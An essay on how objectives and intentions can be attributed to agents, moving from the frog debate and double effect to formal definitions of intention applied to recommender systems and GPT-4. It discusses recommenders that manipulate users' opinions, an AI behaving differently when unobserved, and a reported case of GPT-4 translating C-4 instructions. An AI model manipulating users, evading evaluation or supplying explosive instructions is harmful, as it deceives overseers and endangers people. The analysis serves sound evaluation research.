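For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires are structures of this kind, written in the brain in a "language of thought". Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act in language models. The combination matters because a realist needs a representation that guides the agent's choice. If a program stored subscription figures for a monthly report but never consulted them when it picked an article, we could learn nothing about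 its objective from the figures.

A defender of the premise could reply that this is still behaviour. The engineer tests whether a tally guides the choice by changing its value and seeing whether the program switches. If responses to internal changes count as behaviour, the disagreement shrinks, and the two recommenders have different objectives on either view.

In a harder hypothetical case, engineers train a program to win subscriptions, and it learns that a click is worth 10 and no click is worth 2. To save memory, they then remove the part that tracks subscriptions. The remaining program compares articles by clicks alone, but the value it gives a click comes entirely from subscriptions. It is unclear whether the program seeks clicks, as its structure suggests, or subscriptions, as its history suggests. Real networks pose a further problem, because several algorithms may fit the same internal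 activity.

### What the frog aims at

Philosophers have debated a biological version of this case for decades. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In its pond these are mostly flies, which are food, but it will also snap at a small, dark pellet that moves. The dispute is over whether the frog is aiming at flies, at food, or at small, dark, moving things.

Fodor imagines that flies are the only small dark moving things in the frog's environment. If snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors survive, so did snapping at small dark moving things. He concludes that what evolution selected does not determine what the frog's visual signal represents.

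The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) compares several theories on which content depends on biological function. Three of them give the following verdicts on the frog:

| Philosopher | What determines the content | What the frog's signal represents | Snapping at a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred Dretske (1986) | What the signal has the function of indicating, if the animal can learn new ways to detect it | Nothing definite, if the frog can't learn such ways | No definite verdict |
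| Ruth Millikan | What had to be present for the response to do its job in the frog's ancestors | Food | An error |
| Karen Neander | What evolution selected the visual system to respond to | Something small, dark and moving | Not an error |

Dretske's own example was a bacterium whose tiny magnets guide it down to water without oxygen, where it can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead it upwards to its death. The bacterium has then made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate the lack of oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate magnetic north. Dretske concluded that a creature with only one way of detecting something can't definitely represent that thing rather than the cue it relies on. Adding a second cue, such as light, doesn't help, because the signal might then stand for "north or dim". He thought the ability to keep learning new cues does help, because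 the signal then can't stand for any fixed list of cues. (The table's verdict on the frog applies his rule to a frog that can't learn new cues.) He later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement. The philosopher Stephen Stich doubts that indication and function can provide content as specific as Dretske needs.

Millikan looks at the part of the frog that uses the signal, the mechanism that launches the tongue. It spread among frogs because it fed them, and it fed them only when the signal coincided with food. Neander looks at the eyes and brain, which produce the signal. They can't detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to it. Her account still allows for error, since a frog with a certain kind of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

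The philosopher Paul Pietroski challenges Millikan's answer with a story about colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some of them able to detect red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents a place free of snorf, yet the kimu would walk straight up to a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this consequence and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it.

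These theories are mainly about what the frog's signal represents, whereas the question about objectives concerns what the frog wants. The two can differ, since a hunter may recognise ducks by their outline but want them for food. The philosopher David Papineau does give a theory of desires, in which a desire is, roughly, for the effect that led selection to favour it. But a desire for food leads to eating, then to absorbing nutrients, then to having more offspring, and selection favoured all of these. The same problem arose with clicks, subscriptions and renewals. Papineau picks the most immediate effect for which the desire as a whole is responsible, but philosophers disagree about whether this gives a unique answer.

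Bennett's work suggests that the frog may not have an aim. He allows an explanation by wants and thoughts only if it unifies cases that no simpler description would. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so "it wants food" adds nothing to the explanation. But another animal might stalk, dig or wait by burrows, depending on the circumstances. "It wants food" does unify these activities, because all they have in common is that they tend to get the animal food.

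If the frog's snapping is as rigid as the sea creature's tentacle-waving, there seem to be two facts about it. The frog responds to small dark moving things, and it does so because this response fed its ancestors. Asking which is its real aim assumes a third fact, which nothing in the example requires. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, by contrast, treats the reluctance to accept indeterminate content as a reason to look for a better theory, partly because the same indeterminacy might spread to many states in the human brain.

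### Why history is a doubtful tie-breaker

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, considers a drinks machine built to accept American quarters, which its makers then ship to Panama. The machine cannot distinguish quarters from the quarter-balboa coins Panama minted between 1966 and 1984, which were struck from the same metal stock, so it accepts both. In Panama, however, the quarter-balboa is the right coin and an American quarter counts as a fake.

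Dennett describes a vending machine built to accept US quarters that is moved to Panama, where it is used to accept Panamanian coins. Nothing inside the machine changes. Dennett thinks that what its "accept" state means depends on whether someone chose the machine for its ability to detect Panamanian coins, and that there is no deeper fact to find. Fodor, Dretske and Searle agree about the machine but think people are different. Dennett applies the same reasoning to people, with natural selection taking the owner's role.

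Bennett agrees with much of this but rejects the appeal to evolution, because people were attributing thoughts and wants to each other long before anyone had heard of natural selection. A thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson supports his view. Particles in a swamp happen to form an exact copy of Davidson. The copy has no history, so on the standard theories of function it has no beliefs or desires, yet Davidson's friends could predict what it would order for dinner as well as they could predict what he would. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuition about the copy is wrong, just as people in 1700 might wrongly have thought that there could be water without H₂O.

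However the dispute over the copy is settled, a record of what evolution or training rewarded is good evidence about how a system will behave, because systems with similar histories tend to have similar mechanisms. Once the mechanism is fully known, the history adds nothing to a prediction about that system alone, but it still helps predict what selection will produce if it continues. The recommender that compares clicks will keep doing so after clicks stop leading to subscriptions. If its engineers resume training on subscriptions, however, they will get a program that chooses differently.

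### Interpreters and real patterns

One can deny that an inner fact settles which objective an agent has without treating objectives as inventions. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends this intermediate position with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and random errors then flip some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If one dot in ten is wrong, describing the bars and efficiently listing the errors takes a little over 420 bits. If half the dots are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing.

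Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them one by one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He considers beliefs and desires real in this sense and compares them to centres of gravity, abstract points that physicists can calculate and use but nobody can find by cutting an object open. Saying that an agent "wants subscriptions" likewise compresses a long record of its choices.

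But this test allows more than one real pattern in the same data. "It wants clicks" and "it wants subscriptions" compress the always-A recommender's record equally well. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person could differ substantially, and even make different predictions in places, with no further fact to favour either. Davidson was less worried about this. He thought that an interpreter must interpret people as largely rational and mostly right about the world, and he compared the remaining freedom to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison suits a utility function and the same function multiplied by two, but not clicks and subscriptions, which lead to different choices after the pop-up.

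David Lewis thought the right constraints on interpretation would leave almost no freedom in which beliefs and desires to assign to an agent. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants. An interpretation must make sense of Karl's acts and give him beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with his history. Lewis held that if two interpretations met all the known constraints perfectly, that would show a constraint was missing. He later added that some desires are more natural candidates than others, so it is better to interpret someone as wanting a long life than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

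Lewis's constraints, like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, narrow down the interpretations that fit an agent's behaviour, but he took them to be part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. On his view, an interpretation that breaks them is false, not just improbable. The constraints rule out the interpretation that the program hates subscriptions and always fails to avoid them, but they don't obviously settle whether the program whose engineers removed its subscription tracker pursues clicks or subscriptions, since both are natural things to want.

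### Relative to a frame, but not arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no one can say whether a system is an agent without first making four choices, which together they call a reference frame:

- **Boundary.** A person with a stick may end at the hand or at the tip of the stick, depending on the activity.
- **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, but a causal model's verdict depends on which variables it includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
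- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C can be said to want 20 °C, and a rock to want to convince everyone that it is a rock, so an observer needs a principle for dismissing such goals.
- **Adaptivity.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of the rule counts.

They describe these choices as arbitrary, and Rajcic and Søgaard's title, which puts goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder, suggests something similar. But something can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary, as speed is. Suppose a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30. Her speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground, and she has no speed apart from any frame. Yet it would be wrong to say that she is moving at 5 relative to the train. A simple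 rule converts one speed into the other, and observers in both frames agree about whether she will bump into another passenger.

Much of this carries over to objectives. If we count only the program without its subscription tracker as the agent, the agent seeks clicks. If we count the program together with its engineers and their continued retraining, the agent seeks subscriptions. Both statements can be true, and each implies predictions that could turn out false. The induced utility converts one objective into the other, as long as subscriptions depend on the article only through clicks.

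The comparison with velocity is imperfect, because physicists can always convert a velocity from one frame to another, while a goal over one variable often has no exact equivalent over another. Some frames for objectives are also better than others, whereas in elementary mechanics all frames that move steadily are equally good. For example, someone who describes patients only by their total cholesterol will make worse predictions about heart disease than someone who separates LDL from HDL. Observers of an agent therefore have more reason than physicists to prefer one frame to another.

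An experiment by Orseau and colleagues shows how much the choice of frame can matter and how frames can be compared. A triangle on a grid headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. If the observer assumed that an agent keeps a single goal, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device, but if the observer allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds were about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. The choice between these assumptions wasn't arbitrary, because the triangle's moves were far more probable under the hypothesis of an agent that can change goals than under that of a device or a single-goal agent.

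Abel and colleagues leave open which principles should guide the choice of frame, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as one. Their examples support the claim that agency is relative to a frame. To show that the choice of frame is arbitrary, they would also have to show that no such principle works. Different purposes can still justify different frames. For example, a shop assistant who needs to know what a program will do tonight may draw the agent's boundary in a different place from a regulator who needs to know what its developer's training will produce next year.

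### Why should the pattern continue?

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's view, makes a similar distinction. The intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and the essay treats how well this strategy works for a given observer as an objective matter.

A reader replying to the essay accepts this as an account of the human concept of agency, but not as a basis for arguments about AI risk. People who make such arguments predict that an AI system will behave in a new way once deployed, with catastrophic results. They often explain this by saying that the system will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if "pursuing a goal" only means that the stance predicts the system's behaviour well, this explanation restates the prediction. Nobody has observed the system in a situation where it could cause a catastrophe, and its predictability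 in ordinary situations doesn't explain why the same goal should predict its behaviour there.

One answer is to require the attributed goal to predict behaviour in new situations as well as old ones. This is a stricter requirement, but the reason to expect correct predictions has to come from other evidence, such as how the system works inside, what its training tends to produce, or how similar systems have behaved. For example, "it wants subscriptions" predicts that the recommender will switch to B after the pop-up. An engineer has grounds for believing this if they know that the program tracks subscriptions separately for clickers and non-clickers and updates both figures every day. An observer who knows only that the program has shown A for a year has no such grounds, even though the attribution has predicted every choice so far.

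## Judging an agent by its objective

People attribute objectives to agents to judge them as well as to predict their behaviour. A driver who hits a pedestrian on purpose has done something worse than a driver who skids on ice and hits one, even if the injuries are the same. But if several objectives fit the same behaviour, an agent accused of harm may be able to claim the one that sounds most innocent.

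### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man pumping drinking water into the tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the source to kill the people who live there. The man is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, filling the tank and poisoning the household. Anscombe regards these as four descriptions of a single action, since he does each by doing the one before it. But the results are separate events in a causal chain, from the arm moving to the tank filling to the people falling ill.

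The action can be intentional under some of these descriptions and not under others. As Frey (2023) explains, Anscombe's test is whether the question "Why?" applies in the sense where a positive answer gives a reason for acting. If the man is part of the plot, he has an answer for every description. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the household. If he doesn't know about the poison, he will answer "Why are you poisoning them?" with "I didn't know I was", so he isn't poisoning them intentionally.

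Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but only wants his pay. She concludes that he fills the tank intentionally but doesn't intentionally poison anyone. Few people would consider him innocent, but the changed-link test would still distinguish him from the plotter. If both men learned that the water was now clean, the plotter would stop pumping and the hired man would carry on.

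### Harm that is too close to the aim

The hired man foresees the deaths without intending them, and the doctrine of double effect gives this distinction moral weight. The doctrine, as Foot (1967) states it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, is that one may sometimes cause a harm one only foresees, even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm as an end or a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first and may permit the second if the benefit is large enough and the bomber minimizes the harm.

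The doctrine requires a way to tell what someone intends. In a story that Foot retells, a fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of cavers behind him as floodwater rises. If they used a stick of dynamite to clear the way, they might argue that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces, and that his death was a side effect. Foot considers this ridiculous, because the explosion and the death are much too close to separate. But she admits that it is hard to say what "close" means, and philosophers call this the closeness problem.

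Jonathan Bennett gave the terror bomber a similar excuse, which *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (Fitzpatrick, 2006) examines. To demoralise the enemy, the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked equally well, so he can claim to intend only the appearance of death. Describing what he needs more exactly has removed the harm from his goal, and a vaguer description can do the same. *Plans and their Accomplishment* considers a killer who intended only to shoot "the first mammal", which omits that the victim was a person.

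Fitzpatrick's first reply is that the bomber has mistaken a means for a side effect. The bomber plans to make people seem dead by killing them, so their deaths cause the appearance he wants. He would be just as happy if a miracle only knocked them out, which shows that he doesn't want the deaths for their own sake, but they are still an instrumental goal.

The bomber could answer that his means is to strike people hard enough to leave them looking dead, and that their deaths are a further effect of the blow. Fitzpatrick's second reply is that a harm is too close to an intended means to count as a further effect when the means constitutes the harm instead of merely causing it. Being blown to bits constitutes being killed, whereas diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track only causes the death of a man further along. The trolley case moves along a causal chain, while the bomber's case moves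 between grains of description. Being blown to bits is one way of being dead, just as taking out an annual plan is one way of subscribing. Fitzpatrick doesn't claim that his account removes every grey area.

It may condemn too much, too. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) points out that if killing is the bomber's means of making people seem dead, killing an attacker may also be a means of incapacitating him. Some defenders of the doctrine want to treat the attacker's death as a side effect.

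The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the question of closeness by asking instead whether an agent deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose, and harm comes to them from it. The terror bomber uses the civilians in this way whether or not he intends their deaths, while involving them does nothing for the tactical bomber's purpose. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, object with a story about Jack, who is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam listening. He gets Sam to leave by lying to him about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunken driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack has deliberately involved Sam in something that led to his death, but he is hardly like a terror bomber.

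Quinn could require the harm to come from precisely the aspect of the plan that was useful. That clears Jack, who needed Sam out of the library and not on the road, but it also seems to clear the bomber, who needed people to seem dead and not to be dead. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the problem of closeness has returned. (Requiring the agent to foresee the harm would clear Jack without clearing the bomber, and they consider that version separately.)

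Others think the original distinction can survive without such a change. Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, draws it using Michael Bratman's account of intention, which emphasises the role of intentions in planning. A terror bomber, unlike a tactical bomber, has to plan his raid for a time when civilians are there. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, argues that philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty and that the doctrine needs no criterion of closeness. But *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection remains unanswered, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds no clear resolution.

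### Two formal definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, replace the question "Why?" with a calculation. Suppose an agent does $a$. Choose a set of variables $Y$, and imagine that they would take the same values whatever the agent did. If some alternative $a'$ would then be at least as good as $a$, the set passes the test:

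$$EU(a)\le EU(a'\text{ with }Y\text{ fixed as under }a)$$

The agent intends to affect the variables in $Y$ if $Y$ passes the test and no smaller set within it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows why the test sometimes needs a set of variables instead of just one. Alice gives to charity to help people, look good and save tax, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. She also receives a newsletter as a side effect. If she were guaranteed all three benefits without giving, she would have no reason to give. Guaranteeing the newsletter as well would make no difference, so the smallest set leaves it out.

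Now apply this to the terror bomber, with invented utilities of 100 for an early end to the war, −10 for the deaths and −1 for the effort of flying. The raid scores 89, and staying at home scores 0. In one model, the bombs kill people and their deaths make them seem dead. In another, the bombs cause injuries, and the injuries separately cause death and the appearance of death. The table gives the score for staying at home when something guarantees the result on the left:

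| Guaranteed result | Deaths cause the appearance | Injuries cause both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Civilians die | 90 | −10 |
| Civilians seem dead | 100 | 100 |
| Civilians die and seem dead | 90 | 90 |

A set of guaranteed results passes if it scores at least 89. In the first model, guaranteeing the deaths is enough to keep the bomber at home, so he intends them. In the second, guaranteeing only the deaths achieves nothing for him, because it doesn't make anyone seem dead. Guaranteeing both the deaths and the appearance of death passes, but so does guaranteeing the appearance alone. The smallest passing set therefore leaves out the deaths, and he doesn't intend them. Merging injuries and deaths into a single variable restores the first verdict, that he intends the deaths, even though the raid is the same in every model.

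Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same results here and is just as sensitive to splitting a variable. It differs when chance is involved, because it applies the test to particular circumstances. Suppose that one time in ten, unknown to the bomber, a landslide kills the civilians whether or not he flies. In the first model, he would stay at home if the deaths were guaranteed in the other nine cases. He therefore intentionally causes deaths in those nine cases but not after a landslide, a distinction that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition doesn't make.

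Ward and colleagues also object that, under the earlier definition, the value of a variable that an agent intends is the best one that might result. In their example, a video recommender's best possible result is that a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender can't influence. The earlier definition implies that the recommender intends the viewer to watch only in that case. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the viewer to watch only when its own choice makes the difference.

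Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed in a trolley problem that splitting a variable in two can change what an agent counts as intending. An agent diverts a trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a variable only for his death, the agent intends his death. They consider the second model appropriate when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The verdict then depends on what the agent can imagine, so a bomber who had imagined his victims coming back to life would intend less than one who hadn't.

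Splitting a variable can also add an intention. In another of their examples, studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but gets her good grades, which add 10, and through them a job, which adds another 10. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades pass the test by themselves and the student doesn't intend to get the job. If the value of the grades is instead assigned to a new variable, her sense of accomplishment, then accomplishment and the job pass only together, and she intends both. The second result seems better, because either reward alone would have been enough to make her study.

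What an agent intends also depends on which alternative its action is compared with. For example, a man takes a job that pays \$1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results when the alternative is not working, but only to impress her when the alternative is a job at the same pay that would please his parents instead.

Fitzpatrick's account suggests a limit on splitting. In principle, it should be possible to set each variable in a causal model separately. Nobody can blow a man to bits and leave him alive, so a model of the cave shouldn't treat his being blown to bits and his death as two steps in a chain. With the two merged, the cavers intend to kill him. The bomber is a harder case because people can survive injuries that leave them looking dead, so a model can separate those injuries from death. But if his bombs leave bodies in a state in which no one could be alive, a variable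 for that state has to be merged with death. The verdict on the bomber therefore still depends on how specifically the model describes the injuries.

### Blame without intention

Describing an agent's goal more favourably excuses the agent only if blame depends on the goal. Foot compares merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil with gravediggers who sell the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers aim at deaths, but she says law and morality would treat both as murderers.

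Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention. Write $\delta$ for how much likelier the harm is under the act $a$ than under an alternative $a'$, or 0 if it is no likelier. Write $c$ for the cost of each act to the agent. The degree of blame relative to $a'$ is

$$\delta\times\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),0\big)}{N}$$

where a larger $N$ gives cost less weight. The overall degree of blame is the highest value for any alternative. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying himself therefore deserves little blame if costs have much weight. The bomber could have stayed at home at no extra cost, and the raid raised the probability of the deaths from 0 to 1, so his degree of blame is 1 in both models.

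The probabilities used to judge an agent can differ from the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading a warning about its side effects, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. This is relevant to companies that release AI systems without checking for a foreseeable harm.

### A recommender that optimises predicted clicks

*Agent Incentives* found that a recommender has no incentive to shift users' opinions if it is rewarded for the clicks that a model predicts from their original opinions. But Kenton and colleagues found that this incentive appears if designers fit the model to users' data.

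Each reader receives either a balanced or a polarising feed for two weeks, and the designers want clicks in the second week. By then the polarising feed has shifted the opinions of half its readers, while the balanced feed has shifted nobody's. The chance of a click depends on both the posts and the reader's opinions:

| Reader's opinions in the second week | Balanced posts | Polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
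| Unchanged | 40% | 20% |
| Shifted | 10% | 80% |

Suppose the click model comes from an experiment in which people see only a few posts, so their opinions have no time to change. It predicts 40% for balanced posts and 20% for polarising ones, and the recommender shows balanced posts. Now suppose that engineers instead fit the model to ordinary records of readers' original opinions, their feeds and their second-week clicks. Half the readers of the polarising feed had shifted, so the model predicts

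$$0.5\times20\%+0.5\times80\%=50\%$$

for that feed, and the recommender chooses it.

If polarising posts stopped shifting opinions and the engineers refitted the model to new data, it would predict 20% for those posts, and the recommender would return to balanced posts. The recommender would make this switch whenever the polarising feed shifted the opinions of fewer than a third of its readers.

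Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility, which is also the graphical condition for an incentive. With the click model held fixed, no such path runs through users' opinions, so the recommender doesn't intend to shift them. If the system includes the repeated refitting of the model, it in effect maximises real second-week clicks, and its diagram has such a path.

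Even so, the definitions give an odd result if the whole feed is treated as one variable. Suppose half the readers would shift whatever they saw. A balanced feed would then get clicks from $0.5\times40\%+0.5\times10\%=25\%$ of readers, and the polarising feed would still get 50%. If the shift were guaranteed, the system would have no reason to change feeds. So under either definition it doesn't intend the shift, although it chose the polarising feed only because that feed shifts opinions.

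The shift is useful only together with polarising posts in the second week. A finer model can represent this by treating each week's posts as a separate variable, with the first week's posts affecting opinions and the second week's posts receiving the clicks. Guaranteeing both the shift and polarising posts in the second week gives a click rate of 50%, whatever the reader saw in the first week. The shift alone gives 25% and the posts alone give 20%, so the smallest set contains both, and the system intends the shift. The incentive test from *Agent Incentives* detects the problem without this split, because the polarising feed would get only 20% if opinions stayed as they were.

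Blame is simpler to assign. The polarising feed raises from 0 to 50% the chance that a reader's opinions shift, so the degree of blame is 0.5 before allowing for the clicks that choosing the balanced feed would lose. The degree is the same whether or not the model splits the two weeks. If the engineers could have foreseen what the model would learn from their records, it is more natural to blame them than a program that doesn't represent shifts in opinion.

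A statement of an agent's objective may be correct and complete and still omit what people object to. Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender that maximises watch time for people who will watch anything they like and anything addictive. It can achieve the highest possible score either by showing each person what they like or by showing everyone addictive videos. Both policies have the same objective, but the first is helpful and the second is manipulative. Their scores would differ only among people who could resist addictive videos.

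### What tests of AI systems can establish

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once something else guarantees that outcome. They prove that this definition agrees with their first if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

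In CoinRun, for example, they conclude that the program did not intend to get the coin, because it ran past the coin to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it. They couldn't check every set of outcomes that included the coin, so the test shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself.

Ward and colleagues also applied the definition to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

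In another test, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew how.

Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. If so, like the man who doesn't know the water is poisoned, it would have translated intentionally but not intentionally helped anyone make a bomb. Or it may have understood all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it may have intended to give the instructions. A prompt that named the explosive without claiming any knowledge of it would be a useful control. If GPT-4 refused that request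 too, the user's supposed knowledge probably wasn't the reason for the change.

Some tests can rule out a distant objective before its effects appear. Suppose a regulator worries that a recommender is trying to influence an election. If posts can affect votes only through readers' opinions, then by the MEG inequality the recommender's score for votes can't exceed its score for opinions. So if the regulator finds that the recommender's choices aren't directed towards any pattern of opinions, it can rule out votes as an objective without waiting for the election.

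This works only if the measure of opinions screens off the posts from the votes under every policy the recommender might follow. A survey about which party people prefer would miss the effect of posts that persuade them to stay at home on election day. As usual, a low MEG score would not rule out the goal, because the recommender might have false beliefs about its readers or behave differently when no one is checking.

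A high score for opinions, on the other hand, doesn't show that the recommender is pursuing votes. The system with the polarising feed acts to shift readers' opinions because readers with shifted opinions click more, and it would do the same if there were no elections. The regulator could compare how the system treats readers who can vote with how it treats similar readers who can't. If it can tell the two groups apart and polarises both equally, votes are a poor explanation for its behaviour.

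A verdict on such a system should therefore name the variables, how finely they were measured, and the interventions. "The recommender wants to polarise people" names only one variable. A more useful verdict would be that the system switched from polarising to balanced posts when its engineers refitted the click model on data from readers whose opinions stayed the same, but didn't switch while the click model was frozen. It would also state that the test recorded opinions only as shifted or unchanged, and that balanced posts were the only alternative. The regulator would then know that changing the training data might help, and that the test couldn't detect a preference for shifting opinions in one direction.

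It would also be less sensitive to what the evaluators think of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, someone might say that a person who diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower intends his death, but that a person who does so to save five people only foresees it. The workman plays the same part in both plans. Two evaluators with different politics might likewise disagree about whether a recommender "wants" to polarise its readers, but they could agree on whether it switched feeds.
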